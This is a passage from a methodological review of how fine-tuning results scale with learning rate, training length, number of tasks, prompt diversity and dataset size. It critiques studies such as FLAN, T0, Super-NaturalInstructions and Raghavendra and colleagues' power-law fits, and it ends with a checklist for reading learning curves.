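In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, a sweep by Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) shows what can happen without this tuning. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions from a reasoning model and tested it on 256 competition problems. They counted the result as a success if the tuned model clearly beat a much larger model without long reasoning, which averaged 11.7%.

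| Learning rate | Steps | Average accuracy | Majority vote of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-4 (0.0001) | 50 | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| 1e-5 | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| 1e-6 | 50 | 8.5% | 18.4% |
| 1e-5 | 100 | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| 1e-5 | 200 | 15.1% | 32.4% |

Someone who tried only the highest or only the lowest learning rate would have seen an average below 11.7% and might have concluded that 50 examples cannot elicit this kind of reasoning. The examples and the base model were the same in every row. The high rate probably damaged the model and the low rate probably hardly changed it in 50 steps, although the scores alone don't prove this.

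Du and colleagues chose the best setting on the same problems they used for their results, which slightly inflates the 19.3%. With five settings and 64 answers to each problem, luck can't explain a gap of 11 points. A bigger concern is that they then used this setting for every other dataset, including 50 solutions written by people, which brought the model only to about 5%. They did not run a separate sweep for the human solutions, so part of the difference between 5% and 19.3% may come from the setting suiting one dataset better.

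The length of training can mislead in a similar way. Several studies had found that fine-tuning on mathematics improves mathematics and little else. A common explanation is that models memorize the examples during supervised fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues reproduced the finding with one pass (80 steps) over their 20,000 mathematics solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved greatly in mathematics but only to a limited extent in coding and science, and it got worse at following instructions.

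They then trained for eight passes. On several of the tests outside mathematics, scores first fell, then rose above the base model's. By the end, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA's hardest subset, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on a test of instruction following. In this model, the apparent failure to generalize was mostly due to stopping training too early. Answers grew much longer during the dip and shortened again as the scores recovered, so a large increase in answer length is a rough sign that training has not gone on long enough.

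Longer training does not always help. Ren and colleagues doubled the length to 16 passes without harm as long as the learning rate decayed. When they also doubled the learning rate and kept it constant, scores eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics. Their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing however long it was trained.

### Drawing the subsets and choosing a checkpoint

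Kopiczko and colleagues drew nested subsets, so the set of 200 examples is part of the set of 400, which is part of the set of 800, and so on. A change in the score from one size to the next therefore can't come from having swapped good examples for bad ones. But an unlucky draw for the smallest set also affects the sizes just above it. If the first 200 examples happen to include almost no geometry, the model may seem to need 800 examples to learn what 200 typical ones would have taught it.

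Drawing several independent chains of nested subsets deals with this. The chains will differ most at the small sizes, where the hypothesis's predictions apply. Once a subset uses up the whole pool, every chain contains the same examples, so a narrow spread at the largest size may only reflect that overlap. A pool several times larger than the largest subset avoids this.

Each dataset size also needs its own complete training run. The learning rate usually falls towards zero by the end of a run. A checkpoint from partway through a long run is saved before that final phase, so it may score differently from the final model of a short run that saw the same number of examples.

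When a run yields several checkpoints, the experimenter should choose among them by the quality of their answers to held-out prompts. Loss on held-out text is a poor guide, as Zhou and colleagues found with LIMA. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw the loss on held-out solutions rise while accuracy on the reasoning tests improved. They propose instead using the share of training tokens for which the model's top prediction is correct. In their runs, accuracy stopped improving once this share came close to 100%.

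Choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates the reported result. Suppose eight checkpoints are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the eight scores will be about 7 points too high on average. If longer runs save more checkpoints, models tuned on large datasets will also have more chances at a lucky score.

### Sampling error and seeds

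A test contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

| Test | Questions | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points |
| Multi-step questions of Raghavendra and colleagues | 100 | 50% | 5.0 points |
| LIMA's preference test | 300 | 43% | 2.9 points |
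| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 50% | 1.4 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 50% on the 30 questions in one year of AIME, it runs from about 32% to 68%. Small tests like this make the saturation reading look more plausible because they can easily miss a real gain. If two models score near 50% on separate sets of questions, each set needs about 2,200 questions for a 3-point difference to reach two standard errors.

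Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions they disagree on affect the difference in their scores. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of the GSM8K problems, and one is right on 115 of these and the other on the remaining 85. Their scores differ by 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. The standard error would be nearly 2 points if each model were tested on a separate set of the same size.

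Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model gets different scores on repeated runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, based on running nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. The upper figure is probably a range, since the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points, and none of those listed for AIME 2024 in the paper's table of final results exceeds 9. Even 5 points is more than many claimed improvements, and the paper found that the gains of several published models lay within the variation of the model they started from.

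Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Their survey lists *LIMO*, a well-known model tuned on a small set of reasoning examples, as tested with a single answer per problem. Even five runs may be too few, since the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five can differ on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

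Averaging many runs reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from the choice of problems. If a model always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the others, every run gives 50%, yet a different set of 30 could have given 40% or 60%. If it solves each problem half the time, scores vary widely between runs, and averaging more runs gives a more stable result. Real models fall between these cases, and only adding more problems can reduce the error from the choice of problems.

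Training is itself partly random, for example in the order of the examples, and an experimenter can measure the effect by repeating a run with different seeds. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter base model, the standard deviation across three training seeds was mostly between 1 and 3 points but reached 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in code. Ren and colleagues found their results relatively stable over three seeds.

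*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that three runs of one recipe for reasoning in Greek, identical except for the seed, differed in accuracy by more than any change to the data or the recipe had achieved. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at almost the same length. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and this may amplify the differences between seeds. If the pattern is general, one run can be enough to show that a model has learned a style, but a claim about ability needs several. A study with one run per dataset size could then easily suggest that tuning reliably changes only style.

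### Checklist

Before reading a learning curve as evidence about where an ability came from, check the following:

- For every size, the study gives the number of examples, passes, steps and tokens, and the batch size.
- The authors say which of these they held equal, and their conclusion answers the question that this design can answer.
- Each size had its own search over learning rates and lengths of training, or the authors explain which size the shared settings favor.
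- The small sets trained until their scores stopped improving, and the models finish their answers.
- The subsets are nested, with at least three independent chains from a pool much larger than the largest subset.
- Every size has its own complete learning-rate schedule and at least three training seeds.
- The authors chose settings and checkpoints on prompts that are not in the test, with the same number of candidates at each size.
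- Small tests have ten or more runs per model on the same hardware and software.
- The error bars cover the choice of questions as well as the variation between runs, and comparisons use the same questions for both models.
- A claimed plateau comes with the smallest gain that the test could have detected.

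## Varying the number of tasks and the diversity of prompts

Zhou and colleagues found that more examples of the same kind did not improve their model, while more varied prompts seemed to. Before LIMA, several groups had studied variety by adding new tasks in multitask instruction tuning. This method starts from labelled datasets built for other purposes, such as thousands of film reviews marked positive or negative. Researchers write an instruction for each dataset ("Is this review positive or negative?"), and a program turns every entry into a prompt and a response. They then fine-tune a base model on many of these datasets at once.

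To test whether a model has learned anything beyond the tasks it was tuned on, researchers hold out whole types of task. If the test is translation, the tuning set contains no translation. A good score must then come from pretraining, from what the model learned on the other tasks, or from both.

Most of the models in this section date from 2021 and 2022 and are weak by current standards. The experiments are still useful because they separately vary several properties of the tuning data that later studies often change together.

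### Tasks, task types, wordings and examples

"More diverse data" can mean an increase in any of four quantities:

- the number of tasks (judging film reviews and judging restaurant reviews are two tasks);
- the number of task types (both of those are sentiment classification, while translation is another type);
- the number of wordings per task ("Is this review positive or negative?" or "Did the writer like the film?");
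- the number of examples per task, here the number of reviews.

Three projects varied the number of tasks and the diversity of prompts. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters to make FLAN. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, made T0 from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, collected a much larger set of tasks from 88 contributors and used it to tune T5 models of several sizes, which they called Tk-Instruct.

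| | FLAN | T0 | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 62 | 62, with 39 in the main tuning set | 1,616 |
| Task types | 12 | 12 | 76 |
| Wordings per task | 10 | 8 on average | 1 definition, 57 words long on average |
| Examples per task | Up to 30,000 | Varies about a hundredfold | 3,106 on average |

The projects also count tasks differently. FLAN and T0 treat each dataset as one task, while contributors to Super-NaturalInstructions could make a task out of an intermediate step in building a dataset, such as rating the quality of a question. Some of the "wordings" in FLAN and T0 are arguably new tasks because they reverse the original one, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

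### Adding tasks

Wei and colleagues held out three task types: natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), answering factual questions from memory, and commonsense reasoning. They added seven other types to the tuning set one by one, starting with the type that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out types rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at the end.

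Each new type added several datasets, so the number of tasks and the number of types rose together. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues kept all seven types and increased the number of datasets in each from one to four, where four existed. This improved performance by almost 10% on average, so more tasks can help even without new types.

Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on up to 757 English tasks. They tested it on 119 English tasks of types not used in training and scored the responses with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. The score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, with no plateau at 757. They drew the training tasks at random, so the larger samples probably covered more types of task too.

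Google's Flan-PaLM went further in 2022. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that it was tuned on 1,836 tasks in 146 categories and that the 540-billion-parameter version beat the untuned PaLM by 9.4% on average. But Google had also added worked reasoning to the data, as the catalog *Transformer models* (2023) notes, so the number of tasks was not the only change. Comparing no tasks with 1,836 also can't show where the gains level off, since most of the improvement could have come from the first few hundred tasks.

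### Adding wordings or examples

Training on more prompt wordings per dataset helped T0 on most held-out datasets but had little effect on FLAN. Wei and colleagues tuned FLAN models with 1, 4 and 10 wordings per dataset and found a negligible effect, which disappeared when each task type had four datasets. Sanh and colleagues compared T0 models trained for the same number of steps with averages of 1, 5.7 and 8.03 prompts per dataset. Going from 1 to 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets and reduced the spread of scores across differently worded test prompts on 7.

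This is weak evidence that rewording helps. If the extra prompts made no difference and each dataset's score were equally likely to rise or fall, 8 or more of the 11 would still rise about 11% of the time. The step from 5.7 to 8.03 raised the median on 9 datasets, but the added prompts changed the task, such as by asking for a plausible question to fit a given answer, so that gain may come from having more tasks.

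The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The T0 team invited the public to contribute prompts and encouraged creative phrasing. In one prompt, a Quora administrator asks whether to merge two questions. Sanh and colleagues suggest that adding more prompts had less effect in FLAN because their wording was less varied.

Another T0 experiment increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55. Both steps raised the median score on all five datasets that were still held out. Robustness improved less consistently, with the spread between test prompts shrinking on only one dataset at the first step and two at the second. The added datasets included task types that the main T0 model had never trained on, so this experiment, too, changed both the number of tasks and the task types.

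Wang and colleagues found that performance levelled off at 64 examples per task. Examples beyond that lengthened training without improving performance, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain why adding tasks helped.

This result supports the saturation reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis less than it seems to. At 64 examples for each of 757 tasks, the total is about 48,000, far more than LIMA's 1,000. A plot of the score against the total number of examples would plateau if the experimenter added examples to existing tasks, but rise steadily if they added new tasks.

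### Learning to follow an unfamiliar rule

Real tasks differ in difficulty and in how closely they resemble the test, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by using an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model applies it to the first match. For example, the rule "ana → o" turns "banana" into "bona".

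One study trained small models from scratch on a million examples each and tested them on rules they had never seen. Only the number of distinct training rules varied, so models with more rules saw fewer examples of each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they had seen each training rule thousands of times. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules.

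Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were all alike. Models trained only on rules with repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", scored zero on less regular strings. Adding rules with repeated patterns ("abcabc") did not help, but also adding rules with mirrored patterns did.

The diversity of the inputs also mattered. In one experiment, the string to be replaced could occur anywhere from 1 to 20 times in the test inputs. With 500 rules, a model whose training inputs always contained the string exactly once scored zero, while a model trained on inputs with a range of counts reached 62%. Any threshold for the number of instructions therefore depends on the rest of the training data.

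In another version, some rules did not apply to the input, and the correct response was to return the input unchanged. Models trained on too few rules did this every time. The pretrained model Llama-2-7B behaved similarly after tuning on a harder task that required replacing a word in a sentence and then encrypting the new word by shifting its letters. No change was needed in 40% of the test cases, so a model that ignored every instruction could still score 40%, which would look like partial success if only overall accuracy were reported.

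The small models had no pretraining, so they must have learned the general procedure from the training examples. Success on unseen instructions is therefore not by itself evidence that an ability came from pretraining. But the figure of 400 is a poor guide to how many instructions an assistant needs, because a base model has already been trained on many requests and replies.

### Replacing part of a real dataset

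In a second paper, *Only-IF*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) ran similar comparisons with pretrained models and real tuning sets. They tuned Mistral-7B on problems in mathematics, code and logic, and compared it with versions for which they replaced 10,000 of those problems with examples from OpenOrca, a broader instruction set. The table shows accuracy on an instruction-following test and the average on the other benchmarks, which covered coding, mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

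| Total examples | Instruction following, problems only | With OpenOrca | Other tests, problems only | With OpenOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| 40,000 | 24.0 | 46.6 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 | 22.0 | 40.1 | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| 80,000 | 24.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 | 51.9 |

The broader data raised instruction following by 16 to 23 points and the other tests by less than 2. Quadrupling the number of problems did not improve instruction following but raised the other scores by more than 4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quantity, even on tasks that require strong reasoning. The instruction-following results clearly support this conclusion, but on the other tests the mixed set of 20,000 did worse than 80,000 problems alone.

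This pattern fits the hypothesis fairly well, since variety mostly improved how the model handled requests. The improvement from more math problems is harder to interpret, because the model could have gained new mathematical ability or become better at using the ability it already had.

They also replaced part of a coding dataset with general instructions from Alpaca. Tuned on 20,000 coding examples, the base model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B averaged 64.2% on coding tests. Replacing 2,000 of those examples with Alpaca data gave 67.1%, and replacing 5,000 gave 64.5%. Tuning on 75,000 coding examples gave 66.4%. These gaps are small for tests of this size. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 problems and a standard error of nearly 4 points at these scores. But a second model, CodeQwen-7B, also did best with 2,000 of its 20,000 coding examples replaced, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

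### Spending 10,000 examples

Suppose a laboratory can afford 10,000 examples and wants a model that can handle tasks it was not trained on. It could buy 1,000 examples of each of 10 tasks, or 10 examples of each of 1,000 tasks. Both sets are the same size, so the laboratory can keep the number of training steps the same.

Wang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after tuning on 128 tasks and 54.3 after tuning on 757, a gain of about 2.3 points for each doubling of the number of tasks. If that trend holds from 10 tasks to 1,000, models with enough examples of every task would get roughly the scores below.

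| Tasks | Examples per task | Estimated score with enough examples | Are there enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 40 | Far more than enough |
| 156 | 64 | 49 | Just enough |
| 1,000 | 10 | 55 | Probably not |

With 10 tasks, about 936 of every 1,000 examples would add almost nothing. With 1,000 tasks, the narrow set would be the better choice only if the shortage of examples lowered the score by more than 15 points. The comparison with 156 tasks is closer, because a loss of 6 points would reverse it. A laboratory could settle this with a third run.

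The broad set would take more work to produce. Each submission to Super-NaturalInstructions typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days. And if the laboratory only cares about ten tasks, it should buy examples of those, since performance on unseen tasks doesn't matter in that case.

Tuning and test tasks can share skills as well as a format, so a better result from the broad set would not prove that tuning had taught a general habit of following instructions. Ten examples are usually too few to master a task. But if 200 of the 1,000 tasks involve finding an answer in a passage, the model gets 2,000 examples of that skill, which may raise its score on a reading task of a type left out of tuning.

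### Comparing tuning with examples in the prompt

One way to tell these explanations apart is to put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so if the base model then does as well as the tuned one, it could already do the task. Wei and colleagues report the scores needed for this comparison for many of their tests. In the four tests below, the prompts with examples had 5 or 10 of them, and FLAN had not been trained on that type of task.

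| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English (translation score) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| ANLI R1 (natural language inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three tests, tuning raised scores by 28 to 42 points, and a few examples in the prompt raised them by almost exactly as much. This is better evidence for elicitation than any curve of scores against the number of tasks.

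On ANLI, examples in the prompt did not help, while FLAN gained 8 points. The model may have learned something about inference from the other tasks, or it may already have had an ability that the prompts didn't bring out. The pattern doesn't hold for every inference test. On SNLI, the base model with examples scored 54.7, higher than FLAN's 43.0 without them.

Wei and colleagues also tuned a model on the same inputs and outputs with the instructions removed. On held-out factual questions it averaged 25.5, compared with 56.6 for normal FLAN. The two models had the same pretraining and saw the same answers in tuning, so the gap probably reflects how well they understood the request more than what they knew. However, the test included instructions, which put the model tuned without them at a disadvantage.

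### When held-out tasks share a format

A model tested on task types left out of its tuning data may still have been tuned on prompts in a similar format. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. But when Wang and colleagues gave T0 their own test tasks, it scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of the same base model without T0's tuning. Copying the answer from an example in the prompt scored 28.5. Tk-Instruct, a model of the same size tuned on tasks in the style of the test, scored 62.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 did poorly because its training prompts looked very different from their instructions.

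They found a similar effect within their own data. A 3-billion-parameter model tuned on prompts with two solved examples but no task definition scored 49.3 on prompts of the same kind. On prompts with a definition and no examples, it scored only 22.4, while a model tuned on definitions scored 45.0. A model tuned on definitions together with examples could handle both kinds of prompt. Tuning on many tasks can therefore teach a model something narrower than a general habit of following instructions.

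Instructions can even lower a model's score. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the most plausible ending to a passage, which is close to what a base model does in pretraining. T0's median score was 33.65%, but it rose to 57.93% when Sanh and colleagues removed the instructions from the test prompts. If they had tested only with instructions, they could have concluded that T0 lacked an ability it had. An experimenter should therefore test held-out tasks in at least two formats, including one absent from the tuning set.

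Grouping tasks into types also requires judgment, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested FLAN on inference, they left paraphrase detection out of the tuning set because the two tasks are so similar. A more lenient grouping would have kept it in and probably raised FLAN's score.

### Model size

The benefit of multitask tuning depended on the size of the base model. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes on the same tasks. Tuning improved performance on types of task left out of tuning in the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer, so the tuning tasks alone cannot explain the improvement.

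This supports a role for pretraining, though a model's size is an imperfect measure of what it learned in pretraining. Larger models also have more capacity to learn during tuning, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the roughly 40 tuning tasks may have used up the capacity of the small models. They also report using one learning rate for all models, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

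Eight billion parameters is not a general threshold either, since Sanh and colleagues saw gains in a version of T0 with 3 billion. They suggest two possible reasons. Their prompts were more varied, and their base model had first learned to fill in missing words, which they consider a more effective form of pretraining. If the second reason is right, the kind of pretraining can matter as much as the number of parameters.

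More tasks can partly make up for a smaller base model. Wang and colleagues got 48.0 from T5-large tuned on 757 tasks and 48.4 from the larger 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on 128. These results are consistent with the threshold reading of the hypothesis, under which a better base model should need fewer examples to reach a given score. They are also consistent with the view that tuning teaches real skills and a weaker model has more of them to learn.

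Repeating these experiments on a current base model would be difficult because its earlier training may have included the held-out tasks. OLMo 2, for example, had FLAN data in its mid-training pool. In 2021, Sanh and colleagues had already pointed out that ordinary web text includes lists of trivia questions with answers, and suggested that such material accounts for much of a base model's ability to handle new tasks. They searched the pretraining corpus for their held-out tasks before relying on the results. Anyone repeating the experiment now would also have to search the mid-training data.

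## Adding examples of one task and fitting a curve

In Super-NaturalInstructions, performance levelled off at 64 examples per task, but the test tasks were of types absent from the tuning data. More examples may help for longer when the model is tested on the same task it was trained on. Raghavendra and colleagues measured this for four kinds of task and fitted a curve to each set of scores, which helps test the claim that a small tuning set saturates performance.

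### The experiment

The researchers fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. They avoided instruct models because the developers had probably already tuned those on similar tasks. The tuning sets had 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed.

| Task | Tuning data | Largest set | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K, with solutions split into sub-questions | 7,500 | GSM8K test problems |
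| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 2,700 | 100 held-out questions |
| Coding | StarCoder Self-Align | 10,000 | HumanEval+ |
| Instruction following | Conifer | 5,000 | IFEval |

Answering a multi-hop question takes more than one fact. For example, to say which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, a model must first work out that she was Shirley Temple. Two thirds of the SubQA tuning examples were single-step questions like those that make up a multi-hop question. HumanEval+ is a stricter version of the coding test HumanEval, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, such as using a required number of bullet points.

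The larger sets also meant more training steps. The test prompts contained no solved examples.

### The power law

The fitted curve has the form

P = a · D^(1/b).

P is the model's score in percent and D is the number of tuning examples. The coefficient a is the score the formula gives for a single example, and it sets the height of the curve. A larger coefficient b makes the curve flatter, so each extra example adds less. Doubling D multiplies P by 2^(1/b), whether the tuning set grows from 100 to 200 examples or from 5,000 to 10,000.

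For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, Raghavendra and colleagues found a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. With 1,000 examples, D^(1/b) is about 2.46, and 2.46 times 19.47 gives a score of 48%. The table shows the same calculation for all four tasks.

| Llama-3-8B | a | b | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Largest set | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.47 | 7.66 | 35.5% | 48.0% | 62.4% | × 1.09 |
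| Multi-hop questions | 11.54 | 7.77 | 20.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% | × 1.09 |
| Coding | 27.14 | 23.43 | 33.0% | 36.4% | 40.2% | × 1.03 |
| Instruction following | 31.06 | 11.90 | 45.7% | 55.5% | 63.5% | × 1.06 |

The mathematics curve climbs another 14 points between 1,000 and 7,500 examples, which is hard to reconcile with saturation at 1,000. On coding, a hundredfold increase in data brought only 7 points, or about 12 more problems solved, which is a small gain given the test's large sampling error.

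The value of b depends on the model's starting score as well as on how much the task depends on tuning data. On coding, b was 23.43 for Llama-3-8B, 17.47 for Mistral-7B and 7.11 for Llama-2-7B, but the fitted curves rise by almost the same amount between 100 and 10,000 examples: 7.2 points for Llama-3, 6.7 for Mistral and 6.9 for Llama-2. Llama-2 has the steepest exponent because it started at 8%, and 7 points is a large proportion of that.

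### Where the curve breaks down

The formula gives a score of zero at D = 0, although base models can solve some problems without any tuning. The mathematics curve for Llama-3-8B passes 100% at about 280,000 examples, and the coding curve does so at about 19 trillion. The power law can therefore describe only the middle of the range.

The fit rests on little data. Each line has four or five tuning-set sizes, not counting the untuned model, and the formula has two free coefficients. The tables of coefficients include no margins of error. For multi-hop questions, the fitted curve gives 28% accuracy at 1,000 examples, but the paper reports a measured 36% for the same model at that size. With only 100 test questions, this 8-point gap is less than two standard errors, so either the curve or the measurement could be off. The agreement is better on mathematics, where the measured accuracy is 46.5%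 and the fitted value is 48.0%.

Raghavendra and colleagues published a second set of fits to compare model sizes, and Llama-3-8B appears in both sets. Its mathematics coefficients barely change (a = 18.18 and b = 7.28). For instruction following, b rises from 11.90 to 13.52, so the curve reaches 100% at 2.8 million examples instead of 1.1 million. Within the range of the data, the two curves are less than 4 points apart.

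### Comparing it with other curves

Other formulas describe a steady rise equally well. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling adds a fixed number of points instead of multiplying the score:

P = c + k · log₂ D.

A saturating curve approaches a ceiling C. One S-shaped version is

P = C / (1 + (D₀/D)^s),

where D₀ is the number of examples at which the model reaches half the ceiling and s sets the steepness. The table shows what happens if all of these curves pass through the fitted mathematics scores of Llama-3-8B at 100 and 7,500 examples.

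| Curve | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 48% | 88% | 118% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 79% | 93% |
| S-shaped, ceiling 100% | 50% | 76% | 85% |
| S-shaped, ceiling 80% | 51% | 72% | 76% |

At 1,000 examples the curves differ by at most 3 points, and the standard error of a GSM8K score is 1.4 points. The measured score of 46.5% is closest to the power law, but one score isn't enough to show which formula is right. At 100,000 examples the curves are 16 points apart, so a claim about whether performance ever levels off depends almost entirely on which formula the experimenter picked.

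Formulas can be compared by leaving out the largest tuning sets, fitting each formula to the rest, and seeing which one best predicts the scores left out. The candidates should have about the same number of coefficients, since a flexible enough curve can fit any set of points. A "broken" power law, for example, can bend partway, and according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) it has three coefficients plus three for every bend. With one bend it has six, which is more than the number of points on any of the lines fitted here.

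Interpolating is safer than extrapolating. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) fits prediction loss against the amount of task data, with model size and total training tokens held fixed. The training runs used up to 16 times the amount of task data of interest, so the relevant values could be read off the middle of the curve.

### Model size and leaked test problems

The larger models did better at every size of tuning set. According to the fitted curves, increasing the tuning set from 100 to 7,500 examples raised Llama-3-8B's mathematics score from 34% to 62%, and the 70-billion-parameter version's from 53% to 86%. Because the larger models' curves bend upwards, Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that these models improve at an increasing rate as data is added.

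That conclusion depends on how one measures improvement. Any power law curves upwards when the number of examples is on a logarithmic axis, and all of these flatten on an ordinary one. The larger model gained more points (32 against 28) and removed a larger share of its errors (70% against 42%), but the smaller model gained more relative to its starting score. The value of b also doesn't change consistently with model size. For Llama-2 on mathematics, it was 6.11 at 7 billion parameters, 7.28 at 13 billion and 6.91 at 70 billion.

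Scores could also rise because GSM8K's test problems had leaked into the pretraining data and tuning taught the model to recall their answers. The researchers tested the tuned Llama-3-8B models on GSM1k, a privately held set of similar problems, and scores rose with tuning data in much the same way. Recall of particular test answers therefore probably doesn't explain the gains for Llama-3-8B. The test can't show whether pretraining included many other problems of the same type, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

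### A conflicting result on mathematics

A year earlier, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues tuned LLaMA and Llama-2 models on fractions of the GSM8K training set, from 1/32 up to all 7,473 problems (*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, 2023). They tried two lengths of training for each fraction and kept the better test score. The first column of scores is for the base model with no tuning and eight solved examples in its prompt.

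| Tuning examples | None, 8 in the prompt | 234 | 467 | 934 | 1,868 | 3,737 | 7,473 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.6% | 14.2% | 16.2% | 21.8% | 28.1% | 34.6% | 41.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 56.8% | 27.4% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |

Yuan and colleagues describe the relation as logarithmic over the last four columns. For Llama-2-7B, a logarithmic curve fits better than a power law. The last three doublings added a nearly constant 6.3, 6.5 and 7.0 points, while the ratio between neighbouring scores fell from 1.29 to 1.20. Neither this study nor the later one found a plateau for the small model.

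The studies disagree about the large model. Yuan and colleagues concluded that better base models benefit less from each doubling of the tuning data, while Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that they benefit more. Both studies include Llama-2, which allows a direct comparison.

| | Score with the full set, Raghavendra and colleagues (fitted) | Last doubling | Score with the full set, Yuan and colleagues (measured) | Last doubling |
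|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | +2.3 | 41.6% | +7.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | +3.3 | 50.0% | +4.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 82% | +7.8 | 63.2% | +2.2 |

The gains from the last doubling are almost exactly reversed between the two studies, although both used the same base models, the same problems and three passes through the full set. The studies differed in the format of the solutions, the learning rate, the batch size for the smaller models, and the method of choosing words when testing the tuned models. None of these differences obviously explains why the small models did so much better in one study and the largest in the other. This may be partly because the 82% comes from a curve through especially few points, since Raghavendra and colleagues did fewer runs at 70 billion parameters to save computing power.

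The studies do agree that mathematics scores keep rising past 1,000 examples. *MathScale* (2024) extends that finding well beyond GSM8K's 7,500 problems, using two million mathematics examples generated by combining concepts in new ways. Llama-2-7B improved almost logarithmically over the whole range. The added examples kept bringing new combinations, so the set became more varied as it grew, and the curve can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

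### Tasks that level off earlier

The point at which performance levels off depends heavily on the task. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on one type of data at a time, using from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it.

| Tuning data | Test | Result as data grew |
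|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | GSM8K | Rose steadily at every model size |
| Conversations that users had with ChatGPT | MT-Bench, where a model grades open-ended answers | Rose quickly up to roughly 1,000 examples, then slowly |
| Code Alpaca, a set of machine-written coding examples | HumanEval | Irregular at 7 and 13 billion parameters, roughly logarithmic at 33 billion |

The conversation result is close to what one would expect from LIMA. The paper's abstract calls it a plateau, but in the detailed results the score keeps rising slowly. The two curves also have different units, since the mathematics score counts correct answers and the conversation score averages a judge's grades. The conversation curve may flatten while the model is still improving if the judge no longer notices the improvements.

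Dong and colleagues suggest that the coding results were irregular because the tuning examples were unlike the test problems, and that only the largest model could carry over what the two had in common. If so, a flat curve may mean that the examples match the test poorly, not that the model has nothing left to learn.

Compared with tuning on one dataset alone, tuning on all three together helped when data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful. A curve measured on one task may therefore be too steep or too shallow to predict the effect of adding the same examples to a general-purpose mixture.

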